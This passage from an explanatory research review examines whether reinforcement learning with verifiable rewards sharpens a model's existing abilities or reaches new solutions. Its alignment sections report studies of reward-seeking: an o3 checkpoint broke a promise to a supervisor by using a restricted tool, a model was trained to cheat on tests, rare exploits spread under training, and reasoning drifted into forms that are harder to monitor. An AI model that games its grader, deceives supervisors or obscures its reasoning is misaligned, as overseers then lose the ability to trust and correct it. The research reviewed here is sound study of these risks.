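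Longer training changed more than formatting. After 2,000 further steps at a constant learning rate, accuracy under the lenient check rose from 30.0% to 40.8%. Du and colleagues found features that seemed necessary for arithmetic, since removing them from the trained model cut accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%. Adding them to the starting model recovered only about 6 points of a roughly 34-point gain. They suggest that the trained model keeps these features active throughout a response, which a fixed addition cannot reproduce.

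Like power sampling, prompting reproduced much less of RLVR's gain on harder problems. Adding a few worked examples to the prompt raised the base model's accuracy on GSM8K from 39.6% to 74.8%, almost matching RLVR's 76.0%. On the harder MATH-500, it raised accuracy from 36.0% to 45.2%, while RLVR reached 61.4%.

*RLVR Sharpens the Pencil, Not the Mind* (Bangera and Gupta, 2026) tested whether RLVR changes how a model represents mistakes. The study inserted arithmetic errors into correct GSM8K solutions and trained simple classifiers to detect them from the internal activity of 13 OLMo-2-1B checkpoints. For one type of error, adding 3 to a number, the classifiers' AUC stayed between 0.80 and 0.84 across the checkpoints, and it changed equally little for two other types. A similar classifier, trained to distinguish early checkpoints from late ones, reached an AUC of 0.93 using activity at the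 final answer but did little better than chance using activity at the reasoning steps.

Bangera and Gupta conclude that RLVR changes the model's output but not its representation of arithmetic errors. However, single-attempt accuracy rose only from 58.0% to 61.3% between these checkpoints, so there was little improvement to explain. The study also did not include the model before RLVR, and its earliest checkpoint came after 200 training steps. In the model that Du and colleagues tracked, 86% of the growth in strengthened features happened by step 50. A similar early change in OLMo-2-1B would have ended before the first measurement.

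## When training reaches solutions the base model did not

RLVR can enable a model to solve a problem it previously couldn't, even if each update only makes existing responses more likely. Small increases in probability compound over many updates, and when a solution has several steps, the increases at each step multiply together.

### How small gains compound

With β = 0.2, the exact optimum under a KL penalty multiplies the odds of a correct response by about 148. If the base model solves a problem once in a million attempts, which almost no evaluation would detect, the optimal model solves it 0.015% of the time. If the developers then use this trained model as the new reference and train again, the odds grow another 148-fold and the success probability rises to 2.2%. A third round raises it to 77%. A single round with a penalty a third as strong would have the same optimum as these three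 rounds.

This calculation leaves out the search for the first success. If p is one in a million, groups of 16 rollouts would almost never earn a reward, so something else, such as practice on easier problems, has to raise p first.

Suppose a problem takes five steps and the model gets each one right 30% of the time, independently of the others. It solves the whole problem 0.24% of the time (0.3⁵). If practice on other problems raises each step to 90%, the model solves the whole problem 59% of the time. Tripling each step's reliability makes a complete solution 243 times as likely. With ten steps, the success rate would rise from about one in 170,000 to 35%, even if the model had never produced a complete solution during training.

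This is the best theoretical reason to expect RLVR to reach new solutions. It assumes that the model can choose the right next step and continue from its own intermediate results, and experiments on combining skills suggest that this is often the hard part.

### ProRL and the problems it gained

The best-known case for expansion is *ProRL* (2025), in which Liu and colleagues gave a 1.5-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 an unusually long run of RLVR. Wu and colleagues describe the recipe as GRPO with separate clipping limits for raising and lowering probabilities, sampling that favours problems with mixed results, a KL penalty and periodic resets of the reference model. Each reset replaces the reference model with a recent copy of the model in training, much like the repeated rounds in the calculation above.

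In ProRL, Liu and colleagues reported tasks that the starting model failed at every sampling budget they tested. They argued that the base model catches up mainly in areas where it was already well trained, such as mathematics, and that in other areas RLVR can expand the range of problems a model solves. Four of them later worked with Wu on the problem-by-problem counts of gains and losses, which support only part of these claims.

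Those counts include Reasoning Gym, a collection of automatically generated puzzles, with up to 16,384 attempts per puzzle. Wu and colleagues focused on tasks that the ProRL paper had identified as hard for the starting model. On three of them (a one-dimensional pattern puzzle, a box-moving task and colouring graphs with 20 vertices), ProRL still scored higher at the largest number of attempts shown. On nine others, the starting model caught up. ProRL solved 96% of one set of hard graph-colouring problems on the first attempt, compared with 12% for the starting model, but both reached 100% with 2,048 attempts. On a task about counting legs, ProRL scored 28% with one attempt and the starting model 4%, but with 1,024 attempts ProRL scored 30% and the starting model 40%.

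Of the 48 problems that the second version of ProRL gained, 39 were outside mathematics. The starting model had also left more problems unsolved there, 705 compared with 136 in mathematics. ProRL solved 5.5% of the unsolved problems outside mathematics and 6.6% of those in it. The larger number of gains outside mathematics therefore mostly reflects how many problems were left to solve, which makes it weaker support for the argument about well-trained areas than it seems. ProRL also lost 113 problems outside mathematics, so its coverage fell there too.

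The starting model's earlier training probably matters as well. After reinforcement learning, the preference-tuned OLMo-2-1B solved 12% of the maths problems it had previously failed to solve, though with only 256 attempts at each.

At least some of ProRL's gains seem to reflect more than lucky sampling. On the olympiad problems that ProRL solved and its starting model did not, ProRL assigned higher probability to correct reasoning written by other models than its starting model did. Perplexity fell from 1.41 to 1.28 on DeepSeek-R1's solutions and from 1.65 to 1.38 on Claude Sonnet 4's. On problems that only the starting model solved, perplexity rose. The olympiad gains are few, since ProRL gained only nine maths problems in total, but sampling luck alone would not change these probabilities.

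### Learning to combine skills

Researchers can test the multiplication argument more directly by deciding which skills a model learns before RLVR. Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025) did this in *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))*, using functions that transform strings of letters. For example, if f drops the first letter and g reverses the string, f(g("cat")) is "ac". They first taught a model the individual functions without any combinations, then applied RLVR to problems that combined them. The model learned to solve combinations it had not practised.

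Yuan and colleagues report that the skill also carried over to a second task, where the model could combine basic skills without any RLVR on that task's combined problems, provided it had already learned the basic skills. Next-token training on the same data produced neither result. A comment posted with *From f(x) and g(x) to f(g(x))* adds that the trained model's lead in pass@k may shrink on easy problems but widens on hard ones, the opposite of what we would expect if RLVR only sharpened the model's output distribution.

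Later work supports the main finding. *From Reasoning Traces to Reusable Modules* (2026) used 24 of the same functions and found that adding reinforcement learning to supervised fine-tuning substantially improved accuracy on unseen combinations. But some combinations may be easier than they look. *Compositional Self-Improvement* (2026) dropped several of the original functions because they duplicated others or left most of its test strings unchanged.

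*RL Post-Training Builds Compositional Reasoning Strategies* provides a cleaner test because the researchers controlled all the pretraining data. They pretrained a small model on chains of simple rules for rewriting symbols, then rewarded only correct final answers. The trained model solved held-out problems that the pretrained model rarely solved, even with a much larger sampling budget. Fine-tuning on the model's own correct responses helped at first but levelled off. Solutions hidden in unknown pretraining data can't explain these gains, but the training may have amplified the pretrained model's few existing successes.

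### Practising the steps separately

If a model's chance of solving a long problem is the product of its chances of getting each step right, training it on single steps should be enough to improve its results on long problems. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* with four artificial algebra systems. In one, the model adds three-letter codes position by position, counting A as 0 and wrapping round after Z, so A,C,Z plus B,B,C gives B,D,B. The researchers trained Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with GRPO on 12,800 single operations and tested them on 800 expressions with two to five operations.

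Before training, a model failed to solve some expressions in any of 128 attempts. After training, it solved 22.6% of these expressions at least 12.5% of the time, and its average success rate on this group was about 60%. Success rates on whole expressions also correlated with the product of the success rates on the separate steps, with coefficients between 0.69 and 0.96.

Wang and colleagues assume that a model lacks a capability if it fails 128 attempts. Their own example contradicts this, because a model that solves a problem 0.24% of the time would fail all 128 attempts about 73% of the time. The experiment therefore shows that practising only the parts leads to very large improvements, but it can't show that the models would have failed to produce complete solutions before training if given more attempts. Training also made the Llama and Gemma models worse at some single operations they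 had previously mastered, while Qwen lost much less.

Transfer from single operations to sequences of them was much weaker in other experiments. In *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) used tasks such as inserting items into a list or deleting them. They trained one copy of Qwen3-4B-Instruct on single operations and another on sequences, for the same number of training steps.

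- When the test repeated one kind of operation, practice on single operations gave only small gains on sequences.
- When insertions and deletions alternated, it gave little or no gain, and two other models showed the same pattern.
- When the model had to work on separate branches and merge their results, its accuracy on long problems fell almost to zero, although it handled the single operations nearly perfectly.

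Practice on sequences improved the model on sequences and usually helped with single operations too. A model that practises sequences has to work from its own intermediate results and switch between operations, situations that single-step practice may rarely cover. He and colleagues express this as a bound:

probability of failing the sequence ≤ C × error rate on single steps

C is at least the number of steps, and it grows when sequences produce situations that are rare in single-step practice. Even with ideal practice data, then, a 2% error rate over 30 steps gives a bound that guarantees only that the model fails at most 60% of the time. In the branching tasks, some situations never occur in single-step practice, so the bound guarantees nothing.

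Wang and colleagues used expressions that repeat one kind of operation, which may explain why single-step practice worked better there. The two studies also measured different things, because He and colleagues report accuracy and didn't count problems that went from unsolved to solved.

In mathematics, *OMEGA* (2025) found a similar gap. After training on two skills separately, models often scored above 69% on each but did poorly on problems that needed both. On problems that required a new strategy, accuracy stayed near zero in most settings.

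Training on combinations works better. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined maths problems so that the answer to one became part of the next, and trained on pairs. On chains of three problems, a 4-billion-parameter model reached 69.4%, compared with 40.3% after training on the original problems. A model that already succeeds 40% of the time can improve without finding new solutions, so this result shows better reliability but is weak evidence that training reached new solutions. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, found that training on the number puzzle Countdown carried over to puzzles with more numbers and to unseen forms of expression, although some deeply nested expressions remained difficult throughout.

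### Predicting which models will improve

RLVR on combined problems can still fail if the model never samples a complete solution. *Select and Improve* (2026) trained models on chains of three to five algebra problems. RLVR extended the skill to these longer chains when supervised fine-tuning had included chains of two, but brought no improvement when fine-tuning had included only single problems, even though the model could solve each part. *Select and Improve* notes that this conflicts with Yuan and colleagues' result.

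*Primitives and Paths* (Qu, 2026) offers a way to reconcile the conflicting findings. Before RLVR, Qu measures how often the model produces a complete solution and how reliably it performs each required step when the prompt specifies that step. If the model can do the steps but almost never produces a complete solution, its difficulty is combining them. If it can't do the steps, it needs further teaching before RLVR can help.

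The test used two operations on five-digit strings. F moves the first digit to the end, and G adds 3 to the first digit and keeps only the last digit of the sum. Each problem combined two to four operations, including at least one F and one G. Qu prepared three small models in several ways, then trained each version with GRPO for 150 updates, using three random seeds. The table shows pass@64, in per cent, on 150 held-out problems before and after RLVR.

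| Supervised training before RLVR | Qwen3-1.7B | Gemma-3-1B | Qwen2.5-1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| F only | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 | 0 → 0 |
| F, then 300 combinations | 3 → 38 | 2 → 24 | 9 → 55 |
| F and G separately | 0 → 0 | 0 → 50 | 0 → 0 |
| F and G, then 100 combinations | 18 → 48 | 63 → 99 | 7 → 32 |
| F and G, then 300 combinations | 89 → 100 | 99 → 100 | 53 → 97 |

Three models that had learned F and G separately performed each operation almost perfectly, but none solved any held-out problems before RLVR. Two never improved. Gemma did, perhaps because it had occasionally solved training problems. According to its training logs, it had solved six of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 samples per problem. If it solved each of those six only once, its success rate was about one in 21,000 samples. After RLVR, it solved nearly half of the held-out problems on the first attempt.

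This is some of the clearest evidence that ordinary GRPO can turn a very rare success into a common one. It also shows that this depends heavily on finding the first few successes. Yuan and colleagues may have seen gains because their model occasionally solved a combined problem before RLVR, while the model in *Select and Improve* did not.

Measuring the separate steps was less useful for predicting whether RLVR would improve a model. Two models could do every step but did not improve. Models trained on G only within 300 combined examples scored between 0% and 1% on G alone, yet RLVR improved them considerably. Qu acknowledges that the step measurements have not yet been shown to predict anything beyond what complete solutions predict. The experiment also used only small models and two simple operations, so results on ordinary mathematics or code could differ.

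### Agents that act over several turns

An agent can use the result of one action to choose the next, which creates more chances to combine skills. *Does RL Expand the Capability Boundary of LLM Agents?* (Zhai, Shao and colleagues, 2026) therefore extends pass@k to Pass@(k,T), the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds when each attempt allows at most T interactions with the environment. With T = 0, this is ordinary pass@k. T matters for a question such as the nationality of a film's director. Unless the model already knows the answer, it must find the director's name before it can search for the nationality, so more attempts with one search each won't help.

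One study trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an already fine-tuned model, with GRPO on 200 questions that required searching a small set of paragraphs. The starting and trained models each had 64 attempts at every test question, with up to five searches per attempt. On 100 questions where the second search depended on the first, the starting model solved 77 and the trained model solved 81, gaining five that the starting model had missed and losing one that it had solved. On questions with two independent searches, the trained model also gained five and lost one. On maths problems, which the training did not cover, it gained three and lost three.

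If gains and losses were equally likely, at least five of six changes would be gains about 11% of the time. For the two kinds of search question together, the chance of ten gains and two losses would be only about 2%. Some expansion at this budget is therefore plausible. But Zhai and colleagues describe the gained problems as unsolvable by the starting model at any sampling budget. Failing 64 times doesn't establish that, because the model's chance of solving such a problem on each attempt could still be more than 4%.

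The result is also unusual because single-attempt accuracy on the dependent questions fell from 36.3% to 33.5%. The trained model didn't benefit from longer chains of searches, since both models levelled off at about two. Its searches were slightly more varied, averaging 45.5 different search sequences in 64 attempts, compared with 40.1 before training. Zhai and colleagues conclude that RLVR reweighted strategies the model already had. This is compatible with higher coverage, since successes that become more frequent are more likely to appear within 64 attempts.

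In *What Does Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning Really Improve in LLM Agents?*, Zhu, Jin and colleagues (2026) found larger gains on four benchmarks, and the trained models stayed ahead as the number of attempts grew. The size of the gain depended on how many turns the agent could take. The table shows the percentage of tasks that Qwen3-4B, already post-trained, solved within eight attempts before and after GRPO.

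| Benchmark | A quarter of the turns | All turns |
|---|---|---|
| FrozenLake (crossing ice) | 30.3 → 28.7 | 61.6 → 72.4 |
| DeepCoder-MT (programming) | 34.0 → 29.2 | 48.3 → 59.0 |
| BFCL (tool use) | 3.0 → 2.5 | 26.4 → 30.2 |
| InterCode-SQL (database queries) | 23.1 → 23.1 | 33.5 → 46.0 |

The need for extra turns suggests that the trained agents recover better from mistakes. Zhu, Jin and colleagues compared the two models' next actions from the same situation. The trained model did better in only 42.8% of cases on FrozenLake and 46.8% on DeepCoder-MT, but right after a deliberately inserted error, it did better in 65.7% and 67.3%. After these errors, it also finished 51.3% of tasks on FrozenLake, compared with 38.6% for the other model, and 38.5% on DeepCoder-MT, compared with 22.9%.

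They also compared probabilities on Terminal-Bench, a set of command-line tasks. The trained model's individual actions were only slightly less likely under the starting model than the starting model's own actions. But the full text of a successful run by the trained model was about e²²⁸ times as likely under the trained model as under the starting model. This fits the idea that small changes multiply over a long task. The figure doesn't measure how much more likely success became, because many different runs can complete the same task, and it includes all the wording of the model's reasoning.

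These gains seem to conflict with the study by Oh and colleagues, in which ordinary training lowered the share of FrozenLake tasks solved within 128 attempts. Differences in the starting models and game settings could explain the conflict. The number of attempts could also matter, since a trained model can solve more tasks than its base model within eight attempts but fewer within 128.

Varying the number of turns during training reduced the dependence on extra turns. It improved results by an average of 7.5 percentage points over standard training when only a quarter of the usual turns were available, and had little effect when all of them were.

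### Adding information from outside the model

When a model never finds a complete solution, developers can give it part of one during training. *POPE* (2026) supplies the opening of a known solution and has the model write the rest. In the five-step example, supplying three correct steps would raise the chance of finishing from 0.24% to 9%, and the chance that a group of eight rollouts contains a success from about 2% to 53%. The model still has to learn to produce the opening by itself, but it can now receive rewards for completing the solution.

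Another approach corrects the model while it writes. In *MINTRL* (2026), Chen, Tao and colleagues had a second model check maths solutions after every 512 tokens, up to four times. If it found a mistake, it removed everything from the faulty step onwards and wrote a correction of up to 64 tokens. The model in training then continued from there. Even short corrections can lead to solutions the model would rarely reach. If two necessary tokens each had a probability of 1%, supplying both would make the solution 10,000 times as likely. After an initial phase, the researchers switched the corrections off and continued with ordinary RLVR. Across maths and programming benchmarks, the method beat the strongest alternative by up to 9.44 percentage points.

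When a model trains on text that another model wrote, or that it wrote with help, the text doesn't follow the unaided model's own probabilities. The standard remedy multiplies each update by an importance weight, which is the response's probability under the unaided model divided by its probability under the process that produced it. These weights can become extreme. If each of 500 tokens is 2% less probable without help, the weight is about 1 in 24,000. The correction method avoids importance weights by fitting changes in log-probability to each response's reward minus the average reward of uncorrected rollouts.

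Song and colleagues encountered the same problem when they trained a model with written critiques. The model makes a first attempt, receives a critique and tries again. One of their methods then trains the model to produce the improved answer without seeing the critique. It compares the second attempt's reward with the average reward of the first attempts, so the model can still learn when the critique makes every second attempt correct. Leaving out the importance weight biases the gradient, but in their tests it made training more stable and gave better final results.

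These methods can teach a model solutions it seldom or never finds by itself. Their success isn't evidence that plain RLVR would find those solutions, because a known solution, correction or critique contains far more information than a score of 1 or 0. As with distillation, the extra information could account for the gain. Chen, Tao and colleagues report that their method also works when the model corrects itself, but the correcting copy gets privileged context, so the model still has outside help. A fair comparison would also include ordinary RLVR with the same total computation, including the computation used by the helper.

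### When a capability counts as new

*On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (Li and Liu, 2026) proposes a definition based on "accessible support", which is similar to the set of reachable outputs but also accounts for limits on search and training. Training elicits a capability when it makes already reachable behaviours more reliable, and creates one when it makes new behaviours reachable. The training method doesn't show which has happened, since supervised fine-tuning on a stronger model's solutions may add behaviours, while reinforcement learning may only amplify existing ones.

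They distinguish rare solutions that repeated sampling can find from solutions that require a series of improbable steps. Reweighting is enough for the first kind. They expect the second kind to require methods that change how the model generates solutions, such as search, tools or rewards for intermediate steps. The composition experiments complicate this distinction, because ordinary RLVR can sometimes make improbable steps reliable through practice on easier problems.

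Whether a solution is "new", like whether it was "impossible" before training, depends on how many attempts the base model is allowed, so that limit has to be stated, as Li and Liu accept. Gemma's gain on combined string operations would count as creation with 64 attempts per problem, but probably as elicitation with 100,000. For predicting whether RLVR will work, a sensible limit is the number of rollouts the training run can generate, as Qu suggests. For deciding what a deployed model can do, the relevant limit is the number of attempts its users can make. Choosing the limit before training prevents researchers from adjusting it afterwards to make the result look new.

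In May 2026, an internal OpenAI model disproved Paul Erdős's unit distance conjecture, a 1946 claim about how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. Nine outside mathematicians verified the proof, as The Decoder reported that month in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...*. The proof was new, so the model did more than repeat a known one. But the base model might also have been able to find it, since even a model that only predicts text can combine known ideas in new ways. To show that RLVR made the discovery possible, OpenAI would have to give the model's pre-RLVR version the same problem, tools and computation, and count how often it succeeded. Outside researchers can't run this test on an internal model.

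## What narrowing and expansion mean for alignment

If RLVR mostly makes existing responses more common, a trained model's goals and habits should come largely from human writing. People could then read its reasoning and recognise its faults. This depends on which traits the reward favours, and on whether written reasoning stays readable when training reaches new solutions.

### The case for reassurance

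One argument compares pretraining and RLVR by how many times each doubles the chance of a correct answer. As described earlier, a random model produces a correct five-token answer about once in 10²⁵ attempts. If pretraining raises that chance to 1%, it multiplies it by 10²³, or about 76 doublings. Raising it from 1% to 80% with RLVR takes about 6 more. By this count, pretraining accounts for nearly all the doublings, although the last six make the model useful.

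A reward for final answers puts no direct pressure on the reasoning a model writes before answering, so heavy RLVR could turn that reasoning into gibberish. Yet reasoning models mostly write recognisable language, which suggests that imitating human text still shapes them strongly. If so, their failures should also look fairly human, and not like the single-minded pursuit of a score.

Pretraining also limits what RLVR can reward. The forum post *Shaping the exploration of the motivation-space matters for AI safety* argues that exploration determines which behaviours and motivations the reward function evaluates. Motivations here are high-level features that shape a model's behaviour, not felt desires. If a pretrained model almost never acts on a harmful motivation, on-policy training has little to amplify. The same is true of good motivations, so a model that has stopped acting on one may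 not recover it.

The first two arguments have good replies. The number of doublings doesn't measure importance, because pretraining supplies mostly facts and grammar, while a disposition such as honesty may depend on much less information. Six doublings would also raise the frequency of a habit from 1% to 64%. And reasoning can stay in good English while it leaves out steps, uses words in unusual senses or misrepresents how the model reached its answer.

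### How a rare trait can spread

Selection can make a trait common without creating it. Suppose training reaches the ideal limit described earlier, in which wrong responses disappear and correct ones keep their relative odds. A trait's new frequency is then its frequency among correct responses:

P(trait | correct) = P(trait) × P(correct | trait) / p ≤ P(trait) / p

If the model already solves a problem half the time, a trait's frequency in its responses can at most double. But if it solves a problem 0.2% of the time, a trait found in 0.1% of responses could end up in half of them. Rare traits can therefore spread the most on hard problems, which are also where RLVR is most likely to reach new solutions. Such a trait could be an exploit of a faulty checker or a habit that often accompanies correct work.

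Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (3 December 2026), with co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, introduces Trait Selection Decomposition, a framework for quantifying the training pressures that make a trait more or less common. It aims to identify the pressures behind misaligned traits, so that developers can change those pressures and not only the traits they produce. The post reports that the framework worked across RL pipelines and models.

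A separate group at Cambridge works through similar accounting in detail. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, give each response a trait score s and let ω be the response's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average trait score then changes by

change = covariance of ω and s + average of (ω × change in s)

The first term, selection, is positive when responses with high trait scores gain probability. The second, transmission, covers changes in a given response's score, which can happen when researchers measure a trait inside the model and its internal representation shifts. The second term is zero if the trait is defined by the text alone. Biologists call this formula the Price equation and use it to describe how the average of a trait changes between generations.

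In one experiment, Soubki and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a user's suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. They varied how often the suggestions were right, then tested the models with wrong ones. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion. When the training suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the effect was close to zero.

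So a checker with no loopholes can still teach a model to defer to users who are wrong. But calling this an untargeted trait is a stretch. The example question has four options, so a model that is weak at arithmetic earns more reward by following a suggestion that is right half the time than by guessing. The habit became harmful when the suggestions stopped being reliable.

The Price equation matched the measured change in this habit to within 0.033, on a scale where 1 means the suggestion always determines the answer. For internal features of Qwen3.5-2B-Base, the calculated and measured changes had a correlation of 0.98. These matches mainly show that the sampling was accurate, because the equation is true by definition. It requires the models from before and after each update, so it can explain a change only after it happens. It also applies to any softmax model under any kind of training,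 so describing RLVR as selection does not imply that the trained model stays close to the base model.

*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) attempts a forecast from the model as it stands before RL. The formula for a behaviour's gain in log-weight per batch is

gain = c × share of rollouts with the behaviour × their average advantage

where c is a constant of the training recipe. According to the report, the fine-tuned model already gives a useful indication of alignment-relevant behaviours, but RL can change how common they are dramatically. Predictions improved when they combined a behaviour's initial frequency with its advantage under the reward. The researchers compared predicted and actual reward gains across 318 post-training runs.

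The formula implies that monitoring can miss a behaviour that will later become common. Suppose that the behaviour's rewards stay a fixed number of standard deviations above those of the alternatives. If it starts in 1% of rollouts and rises to 50%, nearly half of the total time passes before it reaches 2%, while the rise from 10% to 50% takes only about an eighth of the time. A developer who checked halfway would see the behaviour in only about 2% of rollouts and find little cause for concern. A behaviour that starts at 0.1% takes about nine times as long to reach 50%, but a larger training budget can make up for the delay.

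The diversity of training tasks may matter as well as the amount of training. The forum post *Physics of RL* uses a toy model to study when training favours reasoning about the reward over habits that earn reward without it. In the model, reward-seeking reasoning comes to dominate if the training tasks become diverse enough, even if it starts with a lower probability. This is plausible because guessing what a grader will reward can help on many kinds of task, while most other habits help on only a few. A toy model can't show how diverse real training would have to be.

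### When reasoning becomes hard to read

Traits that spread during training are easier to catch if a model's written reasoning reveals them. Sullivan and Koller (2026), in *On Language Drift during RLVR Post-Training*, examine whether RLVR makes that reasoning stray from human language. They measure drift as the KL divergence from human text to the model's output, averaged over prompts:

drift = average of KL(human reasoning and answers ‖ model's reasoning and answers)

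They prove three theorems:

- RLVR allows unlimited drift, because a reward for the final answer leaves the reasoning free.
- Supervised fine-tuning has a finite limit on drift, because the model must keep fitting a fixed set of examples.
- For any limit on drift, some higher limit allows a higher expected reward.

The proofs assume finite vocabularies and response lengths, and that humans and models give every possible response a positive probability. They also treat an RLVR run as any sequence of models whose expected reward never falls, so the first theorem describes what the reward permits rather than what GRPO does. The theorem also leaves out the KL penalty. With a penalty, no response's probability at the exact optimum falls below e^(−1/β) times its reference probability, so drift can exceed the reference model's by at most 1/β. This bound is 5 at β = 0.2 but 1,000 at β = 0.001, so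 it is very weak when β is small.

Sullivan and Koller take the third theorem to mean that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up some performance. The theorem doesn't establish this, because their measure of drift also rises when a model becomes more accurate. Suppose people answer a question correctly 90% of the time, and a model reasons exactly as they do but makes their mistakes less often. Its drift is 0.14 if it is wrong 1% of the time and 1.06 if it is wrong once in a million attempts, and the drift grows without limit as its error rate approaches zero. Yet every line the model writes is ordinary human reasoning. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the theorem doesn't determine how much drift a useful gain in reward requires.

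Their experiments are more informative about readability. They trained three small pretrained models on GSM8K, using either RLVR or fine-tuning on written solutions, with five random seeds for each. They then cut each model's reasoning off at ten points. Three other small models, the readers, saw the partial reasoning but not the question, and guessed the answer the model would give. In a second test, the readers were models from the other four seeds of the same training method. Negative scores in the table mean that readers followed the RLVR models' reasoning less well than that of the fine-tuned models.

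| Model | Accuracy before training | After RLVR | After fine-tuning | Readability to other models | Readability across seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 8% | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma-3-1B | 3% | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 61% | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Comparing checkpoints with similar accuracy showed much the same pattern. Sullivan and Koller conclude that a model's language drifts when the task is new to it, but hardly changes when training only sharpens what it can already do. Much of Qwen's improvement came from learning to stop after giving its answer.

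If this holds in general, expansion would make a model's reasoning harder to monitor. The reasoning would be hardest to follow on problems for which nobody has written solutions, which is where developers need RLVR most. The results across seeds suggest that even a second model trained on the same data might not be able to interpret the first one's reasoning.

However, the evidence linking drift to new tasks is weak. Only one model showed no drift, and it came from a different family, so something else about Qwen could explain the result. Tasks also count as "new" here if the model has low accuracy on one attempt, even if it could solve them with more attempts. A model that solved every problem 8% of the time would solve 93% of them within 32 attempts. Some of the lost readability may also be bad reasoning. In one printed example, the RLVR-trained Llama confuses the price of a dog with the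 price of grooming it, which could be a changed use of words or an ordinary mistake.

The experiments provide even less evidence about deployed models, which are far larger and usually go through several kinds of training. Sullivan and Koller acknowledge that the drift they saw was milder than the illegible fragments METR found in GPT-5's reasoning, and that they didn't test the third theorem. They cite DeepSeek's experience with R1, where a penalty for mixing languages made the reasoning more readable but reduced performance, and work by Jose in which removing illegible passages from frontier models' reasoning considerably worsened the models' results. Strange text can therefore be useful to a model, though neither finding shows that training on new tasks produced it.

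### Models that follow the grader

Even readable reasoning may not reveal why a model behaves well. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) studies models that act on what they believe a grader rewards, even when users or developers want something else. Such a model looks well behaved whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. To detect reward-seeking, the researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, changed what a model believed about its grader and checked whether its behaviour changed too.

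They did this by fine-tuning two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. For one copy, the documents described a grader that rewards list comprehensions, a compact way of writing loops in Python, and users who prefer ordinary loops. The other copy got the reverse. The measure is

grader gap = rate of list comprehensions in the first copy − rate in the second

A positive gap means the model sided with the grader. Stating the preferences in a prompt would be simpler, but a capable model might recognise the test and behave as it thinks the evaluators want.

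The researchers applied the method to checkpoints from a capabilities-focused run of OpenAI's o3 that had no safety training. Averaged over three points of coding style and 14 evaluations, the model increasingly sided with the grader as training went on. When the documents described a conflict between two other authorities, such as users and OpenAI's leadership, the model's preference between them changed comparatively little. This makes it unlikely that the trend toward the grader arose simply because later checkpoints were better at absorbing documents.

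A second test concerned honesty. The model had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, then found that it needed the tool to finish the task. The table shows how often it broke the promise.

| Checkpoint | Grader rewards finishing the task, leadership wants honesty | Grader rewards honesty, leadership wants the task finished |
|---|---|---|
| Early in RL | 40% | 24% |
| Late in RL | 87% | 9% |

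The late checkpoint already broke the promise about 87% of the time before it saw any documents, so the documents didn't make it dishonest. Believing that the grader valued honesty made it honest, which suggests that its honesty depended on what it expected to be rewarded. Developers can't rely on this kind of honesty much, because it could disappear when the model believes that nobody is grading it.

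Højmark and colleagues checked the method on models with known tendencies. A version of gpt-oss-120b that Redwood Research had trained to cheat on tests had a grader gap of 86 percentage points, compared with 33 for the original. Their summary post, *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (2026), reports that the gap changed far less in a weaker cheater based on Kimi K2.5. They also trained three models to please one authority each, and the method identified the right authority every time on short Python tasks. But a commenter on the forum version, *Measuring reward seeking via contrastive belief updates*, points out that the model trained to please users showed almost no preference for them over the grader on three of four broader evaluations. The method may therefore detect large differences more reliably than small ones.

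The same commenter suggests that pretraining supplies the concepts of tests, graders and success criteria, and that RL strengthens them whenever they help earn reward. If so, RL produces reward-seeking by selecting among pretrained behaviours, so reward-seeking could arise even if RLVR only sharpens a model. The experiments measured only behaviour, so they can't confirm this mechanism. The commenter also quotes a reassuring result from Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Suppressing the model's internal signs of grader awareness mostly changed its style and presentation, with no severe increase in misaligned behaviour.

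### Why Olmo 3 did not show the effect

In a forum post on 4 December 2026, *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, vigji (2026) applied the method to Olmo 3, whose developers have published checkpoints from before and after RLVR, and did not replicate the effect. The project was part of a training course. vigji released the code and every evaluation output, so others can check whether the project could have detected a modest effect.

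The two results need not conflict, because the models and their training differ. Olmo's RLVR stage seems to have changed the model less overall, since Karouzos et al. and Zhou and Li both measured only small effects on the variety of its responses. Olmo also had preference training before RLVR, while the o3 checkpoints had no safety training. And OpenAI's run may have covered a wider range of tasks, which favours reward-seeking in the toy model from *Physics of RL*.

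The starting points differ too. Olmo's Think version had already been trained on other models' reasoning, so it could have picked up some of their habits before RLVR began. Comparing Olmo only before and after RLVR would not reveal those habits. The invented documents might also have changed Olmo's beliefs less than o3's.

RLVR did affect a related behaviour in Olmo: how often the model mentions that it may be in a test. *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3* reports that the rate was about 1% during pretraining, rose substantially with supervised fine-tuning, fell sharply with DPO and rose again with RLVR. The post also cites a finding by Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute that about three more weeks of RLVR roughly doubled the rate in the 32-billion-parameter Think model. A model can notice a test without trying to satisfy the grader, but it needs some idea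 of the grader before it can try to satisfy it.

The replication is good evidence against the claim that RLVR always produces reward-seeking, but weak evidence about o3. A more decisive experiment would start from one model and vary the amount and diversity of RLVR while keeping the documents and evaluations the same.

### What single attempts miss in capability evaluations

Evaluators often want to know what a model could do after a little more training, for instance if someone obtained its weights. Single-attempt accuracy can badly understate this. When Yue and colleagues trained a model on Omni-MATH, 150 steps of GRPO more than doubled its first-attempt accuracy on held-out problems, with no new solutions supplied from outside the model.

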